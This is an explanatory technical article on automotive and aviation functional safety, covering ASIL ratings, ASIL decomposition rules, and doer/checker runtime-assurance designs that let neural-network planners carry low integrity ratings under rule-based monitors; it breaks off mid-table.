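# Safety designs that let a neural network carry a low or no integrity rating

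## Integrity ratings and the case for rating the neural network low

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers give each safety requirement an integrity rating based on how much depends on it. The rating determines how rigorously they must specify, build, review and test the part of the system that meets the requirement. The methods for the higher ratings suit software that people wrote line by line and that others can read, but they suit neural networks badly because a network gets its behaviour from training on data. Cars already rely on networks to recognise road users and lane markings, and developers increasingly use them to plan the car's movements.

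Engineers can try to raise the neural network to a high integrity rating, or they can leave it with a low rating or none and add a simpler, highly rated element that keeps its output from doing harm. The second approach goes by several names, including doer and checker, safety envelope, safety cage and runtime assurance, and engineers used it in conventional software long before they applied it to neural networks. Its appeal is that the part that is hard to assure can be as complicated as its developers like. Whether a design achieves this depends on five conditions, which make sense only once the ratings are clear.

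### Hazards, safety goals and grades

The main standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, to series-production vehicles. Its definitions are reprinted on a Korean-language course page, *ISO 26262 용어*. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, and a hazard is a potential source of harm that comes from malfunctioning behaviour of the system under study. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, so a safe system can still carry some risk.

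The word "malfunctioning" limits that definition. The part of the standard on early design, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), excludes nominal performance from its scope. ISO 26262 covers a brake controller that sticks, but a camera system that works exactly as built and still cannot pick out a pedestrian at night falls under a different standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". Many of a neural network's errors are of the second kind.

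Engineers begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They list the ways a vehicle function could malfunction, pair each with the driving situations in which it would matter, classify the result, and write safety goals, the top-level safety requirements for the whole vehicle. One goal may cover several hazards, and some hazards need more than one goal. Engineers derive all more detailed safety requirements from these goals. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied this process for the US road safety agency to a generic system that keeps a car in its lane. They set 5 safety goals, then produced 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones.

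The classification uses three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive).
- Exposure is the likelihood of being in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, from E1 (very low) to E4 (high).
- Controllability is the ability of the driver or others nearby to avoid the harm by reacting in time, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

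The three classes together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least stringent, to D. Engineers look up the level in a table, which *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces. When none of the classes is zero, the level depends only on the sum of the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower total gives QM, for "quality managed", which means that ordinary quality processes suffice. Of the 36 combinations, half give QM and only one gives D. According to a note in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the series, QM is not an ASIL.

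Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm give unintended airbag deployment as an example of ASIL D, some kinds of unintended braking or acceleration as ASIL C, brake-light failures as ASIL B, and the loss of the rear lights on both sides as ASIL A. They also point out that automation can raise the ASIL even when the hardware and the hazard stay the same. As drivers do less, they are less able to prevent an accident, so the controllability class worsens.

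IEC 61508 grades requirements by Safety Integrity Level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and sets failure limits for each level, which Lundteigen and Rausand list in *Concepts and Requirements*. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each further level is ten times stricter, down to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4. For a function that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, the limits apply to the probability that it fails when called on, from between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ at SIL 1 down to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ at SIL 4. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* calls the SIL one-dimensional and the ASIL three-dimensional. ISO 26262 also has numerical targets for hardware, but engineers look them up after they have determined the ASIL.

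In aviation, grading starts from the effect a failure would have on the aircraft. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts failure conditions on large aeroplanes into those with no safety effect and those that are minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. FAA guidance from 1988 already included the principle that the probability of a failure condition must fall as its severity rises. Under the European version, as summarised by the training company Sofema Aviation (2024), a catastrophic condition must be extremely improbable, which means about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, and no single failure may lead to one. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this figure comes from an objective of one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that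 could kill, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

The severity class then determines the design assurance level. Level A applies to software or electronics whose misbehaviour could contribute to a catastrophic condition, and level E to software or electronics whose misbehaviour would have no effect on safety. Like an ASIL, the level sets how much evidence the developers must produce.

### Why a trained network fits the upper grades badly

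These schemes address two kinds of fault. Random hardware faults have physical causes, such as a worn contact or a particle that flips a bit in memory. Engineers can't predict when one will happen, but they know roughly how often they occur in a given part. Microchip's *Rationale*, documentation from a chip maker, states that analysis before deployment cannot find these faults, so the system has to detect them as it runs. Systematic faults are mistakes in a specification, a design or a program. They are present in every copy of the product and appear whenever the triggering conditions occur, so engineers have to find them and redesign the product. All software faults are systematic. Two identical computers running the same program protect a car against a broken chip but not against a bug, since both will compute the same wrong answer.

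The failure rates in the SIL table apply to random hardware faults, as Lundteigen and Rausand state explicitly. Electronic Design blurs this with its example of a software component that must fail dangerously less than once in 10 million hours. Nobody can look up a program's failure rate as they would a resistor's. For software, a high rating requires a disciplined process, with written requirements, a design that traces back to them, code that reviewers can read, and tests that exercise that code thoroughly.

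A neural network breaks the chain at the start, because its developers have no specification of the learned function. They have examples and a score to optimise, and no one can write down, in terms of pixels, what counts as a pedestrian. Reviewing the code doesn't help either. The program that runs a network is a short routine of multiplications and additions, and a few test inputs may exercise every branch of it, but the network's behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that a reader cannot interpret. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) states that engineers cannot inspect such a model, or use formal methods on it, to determine whether it meets its safety requirements. That is a little too strong for small networks, about which researchers have proved individual properties. But a proof needs a precisely stated property, and perception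 and driving mostly lack these.

Testing alone does not close the gap. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails dangerously less than once in 10⁸ hours, the threshold for SIL 4, its developers would need about 300 million hours of operation without one such failure. A large fleet could accumulate those hours, but retraining the network would put the result in doubt. Skoglund and colleagues describe how ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, now covers the AI model while ISO 26262 still covers everything around it. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the older process with evidence about training data, robustness and performance in operation, but the network's weights still can't be reviewed like code.

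Rating the network QM removes the integrity requirements on it but doesn't make its errors less dangerous. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a hands-off driving feature in a car whose driver remains responsible throughout, which led their hazard analysis to rate the relevant safety goal QM. Yet if the perception software wrongly reports that the road is suitable, the driver may let go of the wheel where the car still needs steering by hand. Their separate assessment under ISO 21448 rated this event S2 (severe injuries) and C2 (drivers can normally control the situation). They assumed that the remaining risk was too high and did not measure it, so the case shows how such harm could happen but not how often. Still, if any low-rated network's errors can hurt people, something else has to contain them.

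### The motorway example

For example, suppose a car is following another along a motorway, both at 30 m/s (108 km/h). A neural planner, trained on recorded driving, uses the car's surroundings to plan a path and speed for the next few seconds. The planner is the doer, the complex element that performs the function. A rule-based checker uses each plan, the speeds of the two cars and the gap between them to work out whether the car could still avoid a collision if the one in front braked hard. The plans and situations that pass make up the safety envelope. When a plan fails, the fallback takes over, which here is a simple braking manoeuvre that does not involve the network.

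There is little time for any of this, because the car covers 3 metres every tenth of a second and needs 5 seconds and 75 metres to stop when braking firmly at 6 m/s².

The hazard is that the planner accelerates towards the car in front or fails to slow down. A suitable safety goal would be that the car never gets too close, for its speed, to avoid a collision by braking. For example, a crash at motorway speeds could have severity S3, and motorway driving surely has exposure E4. An attentive driver could normally intervene, so controllability is C2 and the goal is rated ASIL C. Without a driver, controllability is C3 and the goal becomes ASIL D.

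By default, the rating would apply to every element that could violate the safety goal, including the planner. ISO 26262 lets engineers lower the ratings of redundant requirements on sufficiently independent elements through ASIL decomposition, which has its own rules. In the design discussed here, the checker, the fallback and the path from them to the brakes carry the demanding rating, and the planner carries QM.

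In a case study, Skoglund and colleagues apply the same pattern to a neural network that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. A conventional monitor uses voltage and temperature, and can block an estimate that might lead to thermal runaway, the self-feeding overheating that can set a battery on fire.

### Five conditions

The argument for rating the planner QM is that the safety goal sets no requirements for the planner if the checker and the fallback always prevent it from violating that goal. Five conditions must hold for this argument to work and for the car to be worth driving.

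1. *Coverage.* Every hazardous behaviour of the doer breaks a rule that the checker enforces, early enough for the fallback to work. If this is false, the planner can produce a dangerous manoeuvre that passes the check, and the car carries it out.
2. *Independence.* Nothing that makes the doer fail also makes the checker fail, and that includes errors in the inputs they share. If this is false, one cause, such as a sensor that misses the car in front, can produce both a dangerous plan and a checker that approves it.
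3. *Freedom from interference.* The doer cannot corrupt or delay the checker. If this is false, a planner that overwrites the checker's memory, or uses up the processor time it needs, removes the protection just as it becomes necessary.
4. *Fallback.* A safe action exists from every state that the checker permits. If this is false, the checker can reject a bad plan correctly and still leave the car with no way out.
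5. *Tolerable interventions.* False interventions, in which the checker overrides a doer that was behaving safely, are rare and mild enough to live with. If this is false, the car brakes for no reason in fast traffic, and its makers come under pressure to loosen the rules or switch the checker off.

A design can still work if its monitor does not cover every failure of the network, but the network then loses its low rating. In Skoglund and colleagues' pattern, the complex component keeps some of the safety requirements unless the monitor can intervene in all of that component's failure modes. Their battery monitor guards against thermal runaway and handles only some of the faults. The network keeps part of the safety requirements for other faults, such as an estimate that sticks at a plausible value or drifts by a constant offset, so its developers must still provide evidence about the network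 itself.

Increasing a checker's coverage can also make it intervene too often. A checker that enforced a 200-metre gap would catch nearly every dangerous approach to the car in front, but it would also brake whenever another driver merged ahead. Unintended braking is a hazard as well as a discomfort, and Abbaspour and colleagues rate some forms of it ASIL C, so a checker that brakes without cause can itself violate a safety goal.

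## ASIL decomposition and its rules

The makers of the motorway car want to rate its planner QM, although the planner could violate a safety goal rated ASIL D. ISO 26262 doesn't allow this by default. As *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains, a requirement inherits the highest ASIL among the requirements it derives from, and the hardware and software that implement it inherit that ASIL too. Decomposition is the exception. Engineers replace one requirement with two redundant ones, assign these to independent elements, and may then develop at least one of the elements to a lower rating.

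The rules are in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9*, which also covers elements of different ratings that run side by side. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) gives three reasons to use them, all of which can easily apply to a neural network. An element may be too complex to develop with the rigour of a high ASIL, that rigour may cost too much, or its makers may have developed it without following ISO 26262.

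### The permitted splits

| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the ASIL of the safety goal before the split. A supplier who receives a requirement marked B(D) develops the software to ASIL B, but knows that the requirement is one part of meeting an ASIL D safety goal. Engineers may split a requirement more than once, and the letter in brackets stays the same, so C(D) can become B(D) + A(D).

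If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the two halves of each decomposition in the table always add up to the original level. This would make sense if each step up meant that failures became rarer by a fixed factor, because the probabilities of independent failures multiply and so their exponents add. But ISO 26262 sets no failure probability for software. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) also point out that there is no broadly accepted statistical method for validating software reliability. Their paper, *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describes the safety process behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away from the road until the car asks for help. *Decomposition Scheme in Automotive Hazard Analysis*, a 2009 conference paper that predates the first edition of ISO 26262, criticised standards for presenting such ways of sharing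 out risk reduction "without any justification". The table is best treated as an agreed convention, and its authority depends on the conditions that come with it.

The two main conditions for decomposition are that each half satisfies the original requirement by itself and that the elements carrying the halves are sufficiently independent. If the elements are not independent enough, both requirements return to the original ASIL (Sari and Reuss, 2019, *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*). Showing independence requires a separate analysis of dependent failures.

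People who treat the table as plain arithmetic tend to forget that each half must suffice alone. D'Ambrosio and Debouk, who helped develop the standard, found in *ASIL Decomposition* (2013) that companies applied decomposition in ways that did not always match its intent. They suggest this may be because carmakers have to divide a system among suppliers, and because designers like to build up from components that already have a rating. Two ASIL B components can satisfy an ASIL D requirement only if someone starts from that requirement and shows that each component meets all of it.

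### What a split does not reduce

Decomposition applies to systematic faults and does not change the targets for random hardware failures. In *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, Favaro and Piovesan (2011) list the belief that it does change them as a common misconception. FS Micro, a functional safety blog, explains that a microcontroller rated QM(D) is still subject to the ASIL D targets for random hardware failures but has no ASIL requirements for systematic failures.

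For ASIL D the target is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one violation of the safety goal in 100 million hours. The motorway car's engineers therefore have to include the planner's computer in their calculation, even though the planner's software is QM. A broken chip there is dangerous only if the checker also fails, so it should add little to the total, but the engineers have to show this.

The standard also requires engineers to integrate the two elements and test the combination with the methods for the ASIL before the split. The confirmation measures (independent reviews, audits and a final safety assessment) follow the ASIL of the safety goal. Decomposition therefore relaxes only the requirements for specifying, designing, writing and testing the lower-rated element on its own. This helps a neural network considerably, because these are the steps where it fits the standard worst.

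### The motorway car, split two ways

Take the car without an attentive driver, so that the requirement to keep a safe gap has ASIL D.

In the D(D) + QM(D) version, the checker and the fallback carry D(D), along with the sensors that measure the gap and the path to the brakes. These parts meet the requirement whatever the planner does, because they reject any plan that would violate it and brake instead. The planner nominally has the requirement too, marked QM(D). Its developers train it to keep its distance and test it as they would any other product, but the safety case does not rely on the result. The split moves the rigour away from the network, which could not have supplied it, but does not reduce the total, since one side still carries the full ASIL D.

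In the B(D) + B(D) version, either of two channels can brake the car. One is a conventional program that measures the gap by radar, and the other is a neural network that estimates it from camera images. Both carry B(D), but that doesn't necessarily make the network much easier to assure.

ASIL B requires less evidence than ASIL D, but the evidence is of the same kind. For example, ISO 26262 highly recommends for ASIL B that the tests exercise every branch of the program. For ASIL D, it also highly recommends showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Neither kind of coverage measures what a network has learned. Lowering a network's rating from ASIL D to ASIL B would also still leave its developers without a specification of the learned function.

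The other reason is that each half must meet the safety requirement by itself. If the radar channel stops working, the network must still keep the car from hitting the one in front, and doing so most of the time isn't enough. If the network fails to recognise a stationary lorry in one approach out of 10,000, it doesn't meet the requirement, so the split is invalid and both channels go back to ASIL D.

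In one example from Werling and colleagues, a car in a traffic jam follows another that swerves around a vehicle standing partly in the lane. They rated the requirement to avoid a collision ASIL B and gave the car three channels, based on radar, camera and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The car brakes hard if at least two channels request it, so an error in one channel can't determine what the car does. They say that, judged on that alone, the channels could have had lower ratings. But perception is imperfect, so no channel could meet the requirement by itself, as decomposition requires, and they concluded that all three had to stay at ASIL B.

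Werling and colleagues also calculate how much benefit the rule leaves out, using a hypothetical set of three sensors that miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate the failure probabilities at about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a two-out-of-three vote misses the pedestrian about once in 90,000 encounters. This is roughly a hundred times better than any sensor alone, but decomposition gives no credit for it because each sensor is known to fail. They propose a numerical analysis of how software faults and performance limits interact, but say the industry would first have to agree on its assumptions, perhaps in a revised standard.

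The C(D) + A(D) split doesn't help the network either, because even ASIL A requires an ASIL argument. Only the splits with QM remove that requirement, and in all of them the other half keeps the full original rating.

BMW's design also has something close to this. In the example, a "comfort channel" does the normal driving, and three emergency channels act only when it doesn't respond sufficiently. The authors therefore place no safety-critical load on the comfort channel. In the production system, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, the comfort channel combines all the sensors, and the car switches to a safe fallback trajectory when checks based on at least two of the individual sensors find a violation.

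### Monitors and redundancy without decomposition

Adding a monitor differs from decomposing a requirement. Favaro and Piovesan show the difference with a motor that must not start by mistake. Its safe state is off, its safety goal has ASIL D, and an unwanted start is dangerous only above a certain vehicle speed. They describe three designs, all with the same check, which blocks the motor above that speed.

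In the first design, the check runs on the main processor with everything else, and the ratings do not change. The second design divides the software on that processor into an ASIL D(D) part, which includes the check, and a QM part. This is acceptable only if engineers can show that the two parts are independent even though they share an operating system, firmware, memory and arithmetic unit. The authors decided that this raised too many issues. In the third design, the check moves to a small programmable chip with its own clock and power supply, which can disable the motor's driver circuit. Such a chip runs no software and costs about a tenth as much as a full microcontroller. The main processor becomes QM(D) only in this design, because the check can enforce the safety goal by itself, on hardware that the main processor does not control.

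They also considered the other ASIL D splits. B(D) + B(D) would have needed two equivalent processors with differently designed software, which they judged prohibitively expensive. C(D) + A(D) was possible with the main processor at C and the simple chip at A. Giving the simple chip the higher rating is more intuitive, but that chip may be a part left over from an earlier design, or too simple for anything demanding. If the main processor runs a neural network, putting it at C would give the higher rating to the wrong element.

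Some elements can get a lower rating without decomposition, because an element that can't violate the safety goal needs no ASIL for it. Favaro and Piovesan rate the motor's driver circuit QM before splitting anything, since this type of motor needs precisely timed signals that a broken circuit could not produce. Werling and colleagues describe a related method for lane-keeping systems, in which an ASIL D limiter keeps the steering force low enough for the driver to resist. The remaining errors are gentle drifts that the driver can correct, and they are usually rated QM. The limiter needs no complex perception, but the method depends on an attentive driver, and Werling and colleagues write that it does not work for Level 3 and above.

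Many monitors, such as memory tests on a chip, only diagnose faults. ISO 26262 grades them by diagnostic coverage. Detecting 60% of the dangerous failure rate counts as low coverage, 90% as medium and 99% as high. Engineers use these percentages in the calculation for random hardware failures. Even high coverage doesn't justify a lower ASIL for the software on the chip.

Redundancy alone isn't enough to lower a network's ASIL either. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes running three or more differently designed networks. ISO 26262 treats a combination of three or more independent hardware faults as safe, and the paper suggests that the same could apply to simultaneous errors in the networks. But it also says that each network may still need measures at the ASIL originally assigned, and it identifies no method other than decomposition for lowering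 that ASIL after the hazard analysis.

Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) draw a looser comparison in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*. They propose one large network with a separate input branch for each kind of sensor, and compare the branches to redundant subsystems under ASIL decomposition. The branches may well help if a camera fails. But they feed into one shared internal representation, from which shared components produce the output, so an error in these shared parts affects the whole output. The paper presents a concept without experiments, and the authors leave proving that the branches are independent to future work.

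### An ASIL D network with an ASIL B monitor

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents FAME, a framework that turns safety requirements into formal rules about how signals may change over time and automatically generates a small monitor program from them. The monitor watches a neural network and triggers a safe state when the network breaks a rule. Yang and Wang write that a network responsible for an ASIL D function could be paired with a monitor rated lower, such as ASIL B, and that this fits ASIL decomposition.

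They don't give the network's own rating, and the proposal runs into trouble with each possible one:

- If the network is D(D), the monitor needs only QM, and the network has to meet ASIL D in full. This is what the monitor was meant to avoid.
- If the network is QM(D), the monitor must be D(D). The table has no entry for QM(D) + B(D).
- If the network is B(D), an ASIL B monitor does fit the table. But the network then needs an ASIL B argument, and both it and the monitor must meet the ASIL D requirement alone.

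When engineers split a requirement between a function and its safety mechanism, ISO 26262 also recommends giving the mechanism the higher rating, since it is normally the simpler element. Yang and Wang's proposal seems to have this backwards.

Their experiment indicates that the monitor is not sufficient alone. They tested a pedestrian detector, YOLOv4, in a driving simulator. The requirement was that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres must be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In another 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the requirement 31 times and the monitor flagged 29 of these failures. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for the share it misses runs from about 1% to 21%.

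In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule covers only objects that the detector has classified as pedestrians, so it didn't apply. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and suggest a new rule, under which a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. A simulator has a record of which objects are real pedestrians, but a car on the road has only the output of its sensors and software, so the monitor would need its own way of finding pedestrians to enforce this rule.

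The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time and under 1 MB of memory, so developing its code to ASIL D looks feasible. The pairing would then be D(D) + QM(D), which is in the table. The hard part would be the independent sensing, which would also have to meet ASIL D.

### IEC 61508 and aircraft

IEC 61508, the general standard, has a similar but more limited rule. It grades how well an element's development guards against systematic faults, on a scale from 1 to 4. Two independent elements of the same grade together count as one grade higher if only simultaneous faults in both could cause a failure. Engineers may claim this increase only once, whereas ISO 26262 lets them split a requirement repeatedly. IEC 61508 also has rules on hardware fault tolerance, the number of hardware faults a system can survive. According to D'Ambrosio and Debouk, ASIL decomposition looks similar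 to these rules but has a different purpose, because it does not reduce the ratings for random hardware failures.

The general standard also covers an unrated control system with a separate safety system behind it, which is close to a QM planner with a checker. In that case, engineers must assume that the control system fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours. At that rate, the safety system may miss at most one dangerous failure in 1,000 to reach 10⁻⁸ per hour overall. If a neural planner produced a dangerous plan every 100 hours, the checker could miss only one in a million to meet the same target. ISO 26262 attaches no such figure to QM, so engineers cannot tell from the rating how often the checker will have to act.

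Aircraft developers use ARP4754, a guideline from SAE International, to assign development assurance levels to functions and to the software and electronics that implement them. If only a combination of errors in several elements can lead to a catastrophic condition, developers can assign level A to one element or level B to two. Any further contributing elements must have at least level C, and the developers must show that the elements are independent. This is stricter than D(D) + QM(D), because level C requires a traceable software process, which is hard to follow for a neural network. ASTM F3269, a standard for runtime assurance on aircraft, instead lets an unassured function operate within limits that assured elements enforce.

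### Guidance on machine learning, and the next edition

ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, encourages architectural solutions, but any lower ASIL has to come from the ISO 26262 rules. As Skoglund and colleagues describe it, engineers first use ISO 26262 to divide the vehicle's safety requirements among its parts, then apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the requirements assigned to the AI system. If the AI system can't meet them, the engineers change the design around it, for example by restricting the conditions in which it operates or by adding redundancy or different sensors. Werling and colleagues criticise the specification for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for the AI component, which they say is not the case at Level 3.

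For industry in general, ISO and IEC published the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 in 2024. It classifies AI by how it is used, from AI that takes part in a safety function to AI that cannot affect one because engineers have separated it sufficiently and control its behaviour. Its architectural measures include a supervision function that keeps a system within safe limits and a switch to another system when a monitor detects a problem. These resemble the doer/checker pattern, but technical reports contain no binding requirements, and this one has no table of permitted reductions. ISO and IEC are now preparing a technical specification on the same subject, TS 22440. The voting and comment period for its third part, which contains examples of application, closed on 10 April 2026.

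The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more restrictive. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA anticipates limits on applications whose machine-learning parts include software or hardware at level A or B, and it says developers should not reduce the assurance levels of items inside those parts. It intends to revisit this position as experience grows. The restriction on reductions applies inside the machine-learning part, so it seems to leave open how developers may divide the levels between that part and a conventional monitor outside it.

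ISO is also revising ISO 26262 itself. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (January 2024) listed AI among the topics the third edition needed to cover and predicted a release no earlier than 2027. Omnex (2026), a consultancy, later forecast a draft for ballot in late 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. The hardware part is ahead of that forecast, with a 12-week ballot on the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* due to open on 14 October 2026. The part with the decomposition rules is less advanced. ISO closed the comment period on its second working draft on 3 March 2026, and the part had not reached a ballot by the end of July. That part would have to change for the standard to accept a numerical argument for imperfect redundant channels, as Werling and colleagues want.

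## Doer/checker designs and the work they shift to the checker

The D(D) + QM(D) split puts all the required rigour on the checker and the fallback, but ISO 26262 does not tell engineers how to build them. Control engineers worked out a pattern for this in the 1990s, originally so that factories could update their control software without risking the plant.

### Simplex

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found a way to improve a plant's yield. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control program had stopped the whole process and cost thousands of dollars. Identical computers that vote on each output don't solve this problem. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it, and if they upgrade two, the new software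 controls the plant even when it has a bug.

The paper's alternative, Simplex, runs the new software alongside a trusted safety controller. Their outputs may differ, as long as each keeps the plant within the same safety requirements. The new software communicates with the rest of the system through the trusted controller, which can therefore shut it out. In a demonstration, Simplex controlled an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller has to keep balanced on its end, and audience members were invited to put bugs into the control software while it ran. According to the paper, such changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

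Sha generalised the idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which Foo summarises in slides with the same title. A complex controller normally runs the plant and may use methods that are hard to verify, such as neural networks. Developers build a simple controller to a high standard on a minimal operating system, giving up performance for stability. Decision logic leaves the complex controller in charge only while the plant is in a state from which the simple one could recover it.

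Sha supported this with a model of software reliability, R = e^(−kCt/E), where C is a program's complexity, E the effort spent on it, t the operating time and k a constant. Suppose a team could write one program with a reliability of 90%. If it divides the same effort among three equally complex versions, each reaches 73%, and a majority vote among them reaches 82%, less than the single program. If the system instead tries the versions in turn until one passes a perfect check, it reaches 98%. If the team spends half its effort on one complex program and half on a backup a tenth as complex, again with a perfect check, the system reaches 99.6%.

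So the gain comes from the check and the simple backup, and extra versions alone can make things worse. The percentages are only illustrative, because they assume that failures are independent and that the check never errs. Foo reports that Sha thought both assumptions were hard to meet in practice.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, cites the Boeing 777 as an in-service example of the pattern. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses the older 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The 777 should fly only where the secondary controller could keep it stable. Both controllers are conventional software, so the example supports the pattern but not its use with neural networks.

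### Monitor/actuator pairs

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, brought the pattern to self-driving cars under the name monitor/actuator pair. The "actuator" is the machine-learning software that drives the car. They assign all the safety requirements to the monitor, which contains no machine learning and shuts the actuator down when it detects an unsafe output or state. A mistake by the actuator then affects only how well the car drives. In their view, this could let engineers rely on existing software safety methods.

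They report "significant success" with the approach, and their example is a monitor that shuts down an unmanned vehicle when it goes too fast. That is about the easiest case, since the monitor needs only one measured speed and one limit. They also warn that designers have to be clever in defining "safe".

After a shutdown, the car still has to reach a safe state. Koopman and Wagner call this a "safing mission" and compare it to diverting an aircraft. The car's mission lasts only the few seconds it needs to stop in its lane or reach the roadside, so there is little time for anything else to fail. Software that only has to stop the car can also be much simpler than software that has to complete a journey.

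### One control cycle

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) is the current edition of F3269, the runtime assurance standard. ASTM wrote it mainly for drones, and its appendices cover a machine-learning autopilot and a ground collision avoidance system like Auto GCAS on fighter jets. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explained its architecture in their paper *ASTM F3269* while the draft was still being balloted.

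The standard calls the doer the complex function, the checker the safety monitor and the fallback the recovery function. It adds an input manager and a switch. If the motorway car followed this architecture and ran ten cycles a second, each cycle would go as follows:

1. The input manager validates the sensor data before the checker uses it. If the measured gap jumps from 40 to 90 metres between two cycles, the car in front would have to be pulling away at 500 m/s, so the input manager rejects the reading.
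2. The checker compares the situation with a trigger threshold. It can watch the car's speed and gap, the planner's output, or both. If it watches only the car, a bad plan has to start affecting the motion before the checker can detect it, so the threshold must leave more room.
3. The switch sends either the planner's command or the fallback's to the brakes and motor. If several monitors disagree, the checker has to resolve the conflict first, so that the switch receives one unambiguous instruction.
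4. If the checker has rejected the planner, the fallback brakes. It may drive less well than the planner, but it must work safely wherever the planner operates.
5. The checker decides whether to return control to the planner in a later cycle.

The threshold in step 2 has to be inside the safe region, so that the checker acts while the fallback still has time to work. Foo compares putting it at the edge to stopping a car just before it hits a wall. Engineers calculate the margin from the fallback's abilities and the delays in the system.

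Step 5 is easy to get wrong. Suppose the checker intervenes when the gap falls below 40 metres and returns control as soon as the gap exceeds 40. A planner that tries to keep 38 metres would then repeatedly lose and regain control. Returning control only at 50 metres makes the switching less frequent. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built Simplex designs around neural networks for a pendulum and a small rover. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), they also mention blending the two controllers' outputs, and they warn that alternating between controllers can itself make a system unstable. Engineers must design the switching rule anew for each system.

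*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a gentler form of intervention for an aircraft that steers itself on the ground. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline. Monitors make their own estimates from GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and the system uses whichever has the least uncertainty. The system can then command normal speed, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data and helps decide when the aircraft can resume normal speed. To provoke errors, Cofer's team trained the network only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe,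 but the slides don't give the number of runs or false interventions.

### The two rules of F3269

Nagarajan and colleagues state that the components that bound a function must have the assurance level that the function would otherwise have needed. If a planner's errors could cause a catastrophe, the planner would need level A, so the input manager, checker, switch and fallback all need level A instead. The published scope of ASTM's standard is less specific and requires the level "dictated by a safety assessment process". For the motorway car without a driver, the rule has the same effect as D(D) + QM(D). The design saves work only if the bounding components are easier to assure than the planner.

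The coverage rule limits where the doer may operate. Developers list the conditions in which they want to use it, such as speeds, weather and sensor ranges. At each operating point, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and trigger a fallback that can keep the system safe. If either the monitor or the fallback is missing, they must build it or forbid operation at that point.

For example, suppose the makers of the motorway car want it to stop for a broken-down vehicle in its lane. The checker's sensors reliably detect such a vehicle at 90 metres in dry weather and 60 metres in heavy rain. The fallback starts braking after half a second, at 6 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one. The sensors also cover only the car's own lane. With these assumed figures, the rule gives the following results:

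| Operating point | Detection range | Distance to stop | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 108 km/h | 90 m | 90 m | Yes, just |
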